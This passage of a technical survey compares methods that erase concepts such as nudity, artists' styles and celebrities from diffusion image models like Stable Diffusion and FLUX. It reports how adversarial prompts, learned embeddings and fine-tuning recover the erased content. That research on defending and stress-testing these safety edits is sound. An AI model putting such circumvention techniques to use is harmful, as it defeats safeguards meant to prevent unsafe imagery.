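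The blocked images make that conclusion less certain. If we count every blocked image as unsafe, the total goes from 9 after UCE to 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA. On this count, only LoRA clearly weakened the edit. He and colleagues interpret the fall in blocked images as a failure of the filter, but the edited models also produced more safe images after full fine-tuning and DoRA. The filter can block safe images, so neither count is exact. The samples are also small, and a change from 2 to 5 could easily be due to chance.

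It is unclear why LoRA had this effect. The main text says LoRA trained only the text encoder, which would leave UCE's edited matrices untouched. In that case, the edit could have weakened because the encoder produced different vectors for unsafe words, while the matrices still redirected the old ones. But the appendix says the text encoder stayed frozen.

A test on the newer model FLUX avoids the problem of blocked images because none were blocked. Out of 50 images, the original model produced 11 unsafe ones, the edited model 3, and the edited model after fine-tuning 7. The original model after fine-tuning produced 9, so fine-tuning removed most of the edit's benefit. This supports the paper's conclusion better, though the test covers only 50 prompts.

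He and colleagues also report that UCE edits last longer than those of ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, but they tested the two methods on different tasks. They used UCE to remove unsafe content and balance the gender of people in various professions, and ReFACT to change the appearance of particular objects or people. They didn't test edits to the diffusion network's weights outside cross-attention, so the study can't show whether a wider edit would have lasted longer.

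### Training against inputs that fail

Several methods look for failures during training so that they can correct them before release. They alternate between an inner search for an input that still produces the target and an outer correction that changes the weights. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{e}\; R(\theta, e) + \lambda D(\theta)\Big]$$

where $R$ measures how well the input $e$ brings the target back and $D$ measures the change to other concepts. Bui and colleagues use the same structure for the opposite purpose, searching for the kept concept that the edit disturbs most.

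Receler, an early example, adds a small adapter after each cross-attention layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapters have about 3.2 million weights, 0.37% of the U-Net's size. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for a text embedding that makes the edited model's noise prediction match the original model's prediction for the target concept. The outer step trains the adapters towards ESD's target prediction on that embedding. Because the adapters change the output of cross-attention, they can affect image features that a key and value edit would not change.

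To limit damage, Receler uses attention maps to estimate where the target appears in the picture. It then penalizes what the adapters do elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|o_\ell \odot (1 - M)\big\|^2$$

Here $o_\ell$ is the adapter's output in layer $\ell$, and $M$ is 1 where the target is and 0 elsewhere. An edit that removes aeroplanes should therefore change the aeroplane but not the field below it.

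Huang and colleagues tested Receler on ten object classes, with 50 reworded prompts for each. One prompt for "airplane" describes a stealth bomber over a desert without using the word. They scored removal on simple prompts, removal on reworded prompts and preservation of other classes, then took the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 99, 50 and 90 give 73 instead of 80. They report that Receler outperformed earlier methods. Preservation could still be improved, as Pham and colleagues raised resemblance scores for kept celebrities by 8.53% when they added varied prompts, without weakening the removal. Receler's adapters are separate from the original weights, so the removal lasts only while they stay in the model.

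RECE applies the same idea to closed-form edits. After each edit, it calculates which text vectors would still produce the target, then edits the matrices again to redirect them. Lu's results for RECE and UCE are fairly easy to compare, because both methods edit cross-attention and remove the target about equally well on plain prompts. Recovery with adversarial prompts was much lower with RECE than with UCE (7.2% against 26.8%), and accuracy on unrelated concepts was only slightly lower (71.7% against 75.0%). But recovery with a learned embedding was still 58.2%, compared with 71.2% for UCE, and RECE did more damage than UCE in the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark.

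AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against prompts that still produce the target, with an extra loss to preserve other concepts. The damage to other concepts was still high in the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark. The U-Net doesn't change, so the model keeps its ability to draw the target. *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) shows that a model edited with AdvUnlearn still drew garbage trucks when the search covered a wider range of inputs than its training had. Training against failures protects mainly against the kinds of input that the inner search can find, and the result for RECE with learned embeddings suggests the same limitation.

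### Removing a range of text vectors

SuMa examines why one round of removal isn't enough. Several text vectors produced the same concept, and using Concept Ablation to remove one of them also removed the others, whose cosine similarity to it ranged from 0.6 to 1. A second search, on the edited model, found new vectors that still produced the concept, with similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4. The concept therefore seems to occupy a range of directions, and removing one vector removes only those close to it.

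To measure how well a set of removed vectors covers a new one, $x$, they project $x$ onto the subspace that the set spans. With $P$ as the projection, the similarity is

$$\cos(x, Px) = \frac{\|Px\|}{\|x\|}$$

A similarity of 0.6 means that 36% of the vector's squared length lies inside the subspace. An unrelated random vector with 768 entries would typically have a similarity of about $\sqrt{3/768} = 0.06$ to the subspace spanned by three removed vectors. Real text vectors share some directions, so the chance level is probably higher, but 0.6 still suggests more overlap than chance would produce.

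Nguyen and colleagues found that three removed vectors were usually enough to reach 0.6. When they applied STEREO's removal step to three vectors instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 85.32% to 3.21%. This sudden drop suggests that robustness depends on covering the whole range rather than on strengthening the edit in one direction. But STEREO's robustness comes with lower image quality, and they report that its FID is nearly double that of methods without this protection.

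SuMa tries to avoid that cost by moving the whole range to a nearby replacement instead of pushing it away. It trains only the key and value matrices, in two stages:

1. It repeatedly finds and removes text vectors for the target. Each search also supplies a replacement vector from an earlier stage, which usually represents something more general, such as "robot" for R2D2.
2. It trains the matrices to map the target's subspace onto the replacement's subspace, while keeping the output for the replacement the same.

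SuMa's replacements are closer to the target than an ordinary anchor word would be. For R2D2, the distance is 0.64 with SuMa's replacement and 1.23 with the anchor word. A closer replacement needs a smaller change to the weights, so it should disturb other concepts less.

Mapping two subspaces onto one also removes an escape route that ordinary closed-form edits leave open. In the earlier two-dimensional example with only the anchor preserved, one text vector restores the target's original output exactly:

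$$\left(\frac{1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_2},\; -\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\right)$$

Lowering the penalty $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves this vector from $(11, -10)$ to $(101, -100)$, much further from any ordinary text vector. As the penalty approaches zero, the vector grows without bound, because the target and the anchor then produce the same output and no input can separate them. SuMa aims for the same result across a whole subspace. A real concept may still extend into directions the search missed, so this guarantee doesn't cover everything that might produce it.

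Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa for narrow concepts such as characters, celebrities and dog breeds. They report attack success rates comparable to STEREO's, with FID and CLIP scores close to those of methods that don't aim for robustness. In their example, the edited model draws a semi-trailer truck in place of a garbage truck. They credit DUO with already combining robustness and good image quality for nudity, but argue that it struggles when the target and its replacement look alike.

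### Whether wider edits are more robust

Lu's comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u comes closest to isolating the effect of scope. Both versions used the same loss and trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate. They damaged unrelated concepts about equally, leaving accuracy at 71.3% for ESD-x and 70.4% for ESD-u. But a learned embedding recovered the target in 65.9% of images after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u.

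On plain prompts, though, ESD-u removed the target more reliably than ESD-x. The classifier still recognised it in 1.0% of images after ESD-u, compared with 3.6% after ESD-x. The equal damage may also be specific to this test, which covers only about a dozen mostly dissimilar objects and styles. When Lee and colleagues removed 100 artists' styles, ESD-u damaged images of celebrities far more than ESD-x did.

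Success on plain prompts predicts robustness poorly, so matching the edits on it wouldn't settle the question either. UCE, RECE and ESD-x all edit cross-attention and were within a percentage point of each other on plain prompts, but their recovery rates with adversarial prompts ranged from 7.2% to 26.8%. Task Vector removed slightly less than ESD-u on plain prompts, but a learned embedding recovered its targets in only 6.2% of images.

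The advantage of a wider edit also depends on the test. ESD-u and Task Vector were more robust than all three cross-attention edits against learned embeddings and continued images, but RECE was more robust than either against adversarial prompts. In Lu's test that changes how the model samples images, the recovery rate was 13.0% for RECE, 27.7% for ESD-u and 30.7% for ESD-x. The test keeps the best match from 24 attempts for every method, so these rates are higher than a user would normally see.

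If SuMa's results hold up in independent tests, even an edit limited to the key and value matrices can resist a broad search over text inputs with little loss of image quality. Such an edit leaves the layers that process image features unchanged, so starting generation from a partly finished picture of the target would be a harder test. None of these studies compares the two kinds of edit fairly, which would require giving both the same training against inputs that defeat the edit and matching them on damage to other concepts.

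## Larger models and models without separate cross-attention layers

Most of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models. Stable Diffusion XL also has cross-attention layers, though more and larger ones, so the same edits can run on it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a model from Black Forest Labs, have no separate cross-attention layers, so a cross-attention edit has no exact equivalent in these models.

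### Closed-form edits in Stable Diffusion XL

Novello and Tonello found that closed-form edits are much worse at removing styles and nudity from Stable Diffusion XL than from version 1.5. Using UCE to remove Van Gogh's style from the larger model lowered the CLIP score for that style only from 33.81 to 33.56. They attribute the difference to the model's size. Its key and value matrices have 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in version 1.5, and information about a concept may be spread thinly across them.

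Model size alone probably isn't the explanation. UCE applies the same linear transformation to the text vectors regardless of how many key and value weights the model has. Basu and colleagues also removed styles from Stable Diffusion XL with closed-form edits to the few layers that control style.

Another possible cause is that this model also receives the prompt by a second route, a summary vector of the whole prompt added to the noise-level input. A key and value edit doesn't change this route, and an overall style might depend on it more than a particular face does. This would fit the finding that ordinary closed-form edits still worked for celebrities and objects, but Novello and Tonello don't test this explanation.

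Making UCE stronger didn't help, because the images stopped matching their prompts. Their own method, SPACE, is the one that adds a penalty favouring zeros to UCE's objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

Each round has three steps:

1. Move the matrix a small step in the direction that reduces $\mathcal{L}$, using only text vectors.
2. Move every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross over.
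3. Carry part of the latest change into the next round, which speeds up convergence.

A thousand rounds take under two minutes, while Concept Ablation takes 17 minutes on the same hardware. Without the penalty, the edited model's pictures look much like UCE's, so the zeros matter more than the repetition.

However, the penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to how far they have moved. For an entry that the concept terms don't affect, the best value is

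$$w = \text{sign}(w^{o})\,\max\!\Big(|w^{o}| - \frac{\lambda}{2\lambda_2},\; 0\Big)$$

With the settings for artists' styles, $\lambda = 0.0225$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, such a weight shrinks by about 0.011, and anything smaller than that becomes zero. Between 80% and 90% of the entries become zero. SPACE therefore changes the keys and values for nearly every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the target.

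The damage shows in the CLIP scores after removing Van Gogh:

| Method | Van Gogh (removed) | Monet | Picasso | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.81 | 33.67 | 34.06 | 35.53 |
| UCE | 33.56 | 33.60 | 33.68 | 35.52 |
| Concept Ablation | 31.29 | 31.40 | 31.49 | 34.53 |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 31.88 | 27.85 | 30.99 |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than the other methods did, but Picasso's and Warhol's styles were degraded even more than his. Novello and Tonello say that SPACE has the best trade-off between removal and preservation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The damage to other styles was smaller when they removed Van Gogh and Monet together, with Picasso at 30.90.

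For nudity, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE. The two methods used different target phrases because each worked better with a different one.

A test on Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL, allows a fairer comparison with UCE because it varies SPACE's strength. Novello and Tonello measured the change to ordinary pictures with the Kernel Inception Distance, a metric related to FID. The original model produced 78 images with nudity. At a distance of 0.004, UCE left 55 and SPACE left 48 or 51, depending on the setting. SPACE reached 19 only at a distance of 0.011, so much of its advantage over UCE seems to come from a stronger edit.

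The robustness tests of SPACE use only Stable Diffusion 1.5. On one set of adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell, the share of nude images fell from 98% to 65% with UCE, 28% with SPACE and 18% with RECE. On another set, MMA-Diffusion, the share was 14% with SPACE and 21% with RECE. Other researchers had written these prompts in advance, so the results don't show how well SPACE would resist prompts found by searching against the edited model itself.

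### How joint attention mixes text and image

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer. They also predict a velocity, the direction of travel along a straight path between noise and image, instead of the noise. Most training losses still work when velocity predictions replace noise predictions, but the lack of separate cross-attention layers is harder to adapt to.

As *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) describes, Stable Diffusion 3 puts text and image tokens through one joint attention operation. In what researchers call a dual-stream block, text and image have their own query, key and value matrices, but every token can attend to every other token. With $x$ for image and $t$ for text, the attention scores form four groups:

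$$\begin{pmatrix} Q_x K_x^\top & Q_x K_t^\top \\ Q_t K_x^\top & Q_t K_t^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The top right group brings information from the text into the image, as cross-attention does. The bottom left group brings information from the image into the text, which never happens in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

This weakens the locality argument. Suppose an editor adds $\Delta W$ to a text-side key matrix and wants to leave pictures of horses unchanged.

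1. Before the first block, the vector for "horse", $t^{(0)}$, depends only on the prompt. The block rescales and shifts it according to the noise level, which already complicates a closed-form edit, but the picture has no influence yet.
2. In the first block, the text token attends to the image tokens and adds the result to its own vector:

$$t^{(1)} = t^{(0)} + g\big(t^{(0)}, x^{(0)}\big)$$

3. In the second block, leaving the rescaling aside, the edit shifts the key for "horse" by

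$$\Delta W\,t^{(1)} = \Delta W\,t^{(0)} + \Delta W\,g\big(t^{(0)}, x^{(0)}\big)$$

The editor can make the first term zero by adding "horse" to the list of concepts to preserve. A list of text vectors can't cover the second term, because that term depends on the partly denoised image and therefore changes with the initial noise and the denoising step. Later blocks mix in more of the image.

In the U-Net, the editor had to protect one vector for each token in a given prompt. In a model without separate cross-attention layers, the same token produces a range of vectors because the image changes the text tokens. Image features vary in a similar way, which makes self-attention edits risky. The architecture no longer guarantees that text-side edits are local, but they may still be fairly local if the image changes the text tokens only slightly, or mostly in directions that $\Delta W$ ignores.

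### Editing where the prompt enters

The projection layers before the first block still receive text alone. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied UCE to two of these layers in FLUX, one that receives token vectors from the T5 text encoder and one that receives a summary vector from CLIP. The exact guarantee holds here, so if the edit leaves both layers' outputs unchanged for a prompt, the picture stays the same.

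*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes the same approach for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but warns that these methods' assumptions may not fully hold for the newer models. Grebe and colleagues couldn't apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5, because that model combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before projecting them.

The paper that introduced GEM compared it and UCE on FLUX, along with other methods that train low-rank adapters inside the transformer. GEM pulls the prediction for the target towards the original model's prediction for an anchor and pushes it away from the original prediction for the target. EraseFlow trains the model to follow the generation path of a safe prompt when it receives the target prompt. The FID column measures distance from FLUX's own pictures, and the last two columns show the average share of other celebrities or characters that remained recognisable.

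| Method | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, plain prompts | FID | Celebrities kept after removing Einstein | Characters kept after removing Son Goku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 20.2% | 77% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 18.7% | 73% | 2.47 | 77% | 95% |
| ESD | 17.6% | 56% | 4.12 | 55% | 71% |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 42% | 8.32 | 58% | 68% |
| GEM | 6.8% | 10% | 8.20 | 83% | 77% |

Every method left Einstein and Son Goku recognisable in at most 2 of 100 images, so the last two columns compare the methods at nearly equal removal. UCE, the only one of these edits confined to the text input, preserved other characters best by a wide margin and came second on celebrities, even without a list of concepts to preserve. This is good evidence that a text-only edit can still be local in FLUX when the target has a distinctive name, although the methods also differ in their losses.

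UCE barely reduced nudity. Grebe and colleagues report that it suppressed explicit content in 27 of 100 images from plain prompts, but the unedited model had already produced 23 images without explicit content. The wording may partly explain the weak effect, since the edit targeted "nudity" and the test prompts said "naked person". With a longer target phrase that included "naked", 75 images still contained nudity, but UCE may have redirected only part of that phrase.

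Chatthee and colleagues also tried editing only a text projection layer in Z-Image, a newer model. Their example pictures show the target gone and other concepts intact, but they give no measurements. In another test, pushing away only the target's own tokens seemed to disturb background and pose less than also pushing away the marker that ends the prompt.

An editor can also change the text encoder, one step earlier. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) replaces FLUX's CLIP encoder with an edited one and changes nothing else. Nudity fell by nearly half, while the CLIP score on COCO captions stayed the same. In FLUX, CLIP supplies only the summary vector, so one vector per prompt seems to have considerable influence on nudity. The result also supports Kim and Qi's point that an edited encoder can work in other models,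 though another encoder edit, Diff-QuickFix, had only a limited effect.

### Training inside the joint blocks

*FlowErase-RL* describes EraseAnything, an early removal method for FLUX, which trains low-rank adapters in two alternating stages. One stage uses an ESD-style loss and, like Forget-Me-Not, reduces attention to the target's tokens. The other trains the model to preserve unrelated concepts.

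EraseAnything's reported success depends heavily on who measured it. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which introduces a successor, reports 605 exposed body parts for FLUX, 199 after EraseAnything (a 67% drop) and 182 after the newer method, with almost no change in FID. When Grebe and colleagues tested EraseAnything's published checkpoint, the share of I2P images with nudity fell from 20.2% to 17.7%, a relative drop of about 12%. One test counted body parts and the other counted images, but the gap is still very large.

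In FLUX, the name "ESD" also refers to a method that matches neither ESD-x nor ESD-u. Grebe and colleagues trained adapters on the query and key matrices for both text and image in the dual-stream blocks. The adapters have about 7.5 million weights, while the model has 12 billion. The image-side matrices process every picture regardless of the prompt, so training only the attention layers no longer limits training to the text side.

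GEM trains the same matrices as ESD, so the two losses can be compared without a difference in which weights are trained. With the strength of GEM's push set to 0.3, the two methods did almost equal damage, as measured by FID (4.13 for GEM and 4.12 for ESD). GEM left nudity in fewer I2P images than ESD (12.8% compared with 17.6%), but in more images from plain prompts (75% compared with 56%).

The strength of an edit is hard to control in these models too. Raising the strength of GEM's push from 0.75 to 1 cut nudity on I2P prompts from 11.4% to 4.4% but roughly tripled FID, from 5.35 to 16.02. EraseFlow changed even more abruptly when it removed the cartoon character Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3.5. After 14 rounds of training, the model still drew Stitch in about 77% of images. After 15, it never drew him, but it drew the three characters it should have kept in only about 30% of images.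 GEM left Stitch in 2% of images and kept the others in 90%.

We know less about robustness. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, 64% of unedited FLUX's images contained nudity, compared with 62% after ESD, 55% after UCE and 29% after GEM. But those prompts target Stable Diffusion, and Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test GEM against deliberate attempts to circumvent it. Ordinary further training can also weaken an edit in FLUX, as He and colleagues found with UCE.

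### Comparing scopes when text and image share weights

Unlike the dual-stream blocks, Z-Image uses the same query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens, so any change to one of these matrices directly affects the processing of both the image and the prompt. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training these shared matrices with existing removal methods made the model produce noise, whichever layers were chosen.

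Their solution adds the change only when the matrix processes a text token:

$$\text{image token: } W x \qquad\qquad \text{text token: } (W + \Delta W)\,t$$

With this restriction, the same methods produced pictures again. Among work on the newer models, this is the closest to a test of a narrow edit against a wide one with the same loss, and the result favours the narrow edit. But the evidence is again example pictures, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, as the difference between Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation suggests. A text-only change, like the gate in Concept Pinpoint Eraser, also has to stay separate from the original weights, so it is easy to delete.

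Z-Erase, the full method, also adjusts how much weight it gives to preserving other concepts. Whenever the loss on those concepts rises faster than a set tolerance, their weight goes up. Jiang and colleagues removed nudity from Z-Image Turbo and measured the results on I2P prompts and COCO captions:

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
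| ESD-x | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

ESD-x and ESD-u share a loss, but their similar results provide little evidence about how narrow and wide edits compare. Both ran under the text-only restriction, and the paper's main text doesn't explain which layers the names refer to in a model without cross-attention. UCE changed FLUX's ordinary pictures least but did the most damage here, so its locality doesn't carry over to every new architecture.

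Most of Z-Erase's preservation comes from the preservation term in its loss. Without that term, the text-only edit left fewer exposed body parts (148 instead of 161) but raised FID to 30.04 instead of 26.46. The edit was only moderately robust. The most effective attack recovered nudity in 43% of attempts, compared with 44% for EraseAnything. The same attack succeeded 93% of the time when attention to the target's tokens was set to zero without any training.

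Concepts can also be removed without editing attention. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) switch off selected neurons in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. They choose the neurons by comparing finished images instead of individual denoising steps. For objects such as guns and knives, the target remained recognisable in 43% of images, compared with 78% after ESD, and FID was 43.6 compared with 56.3. They also varied which parts of the network the method could switch off while keeping the loss the same. Feed-forward and normalization layers together gave the best results, which suggests that the most useful weights to edit in FLUX may lie outside attention.

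That test compares types of layer, though, not a text-only edit with one that can change the whole transformer. None of these papers trains both kinds of edit with the same loss at several strengths and compares the damage they do when they remove the concept equally well.
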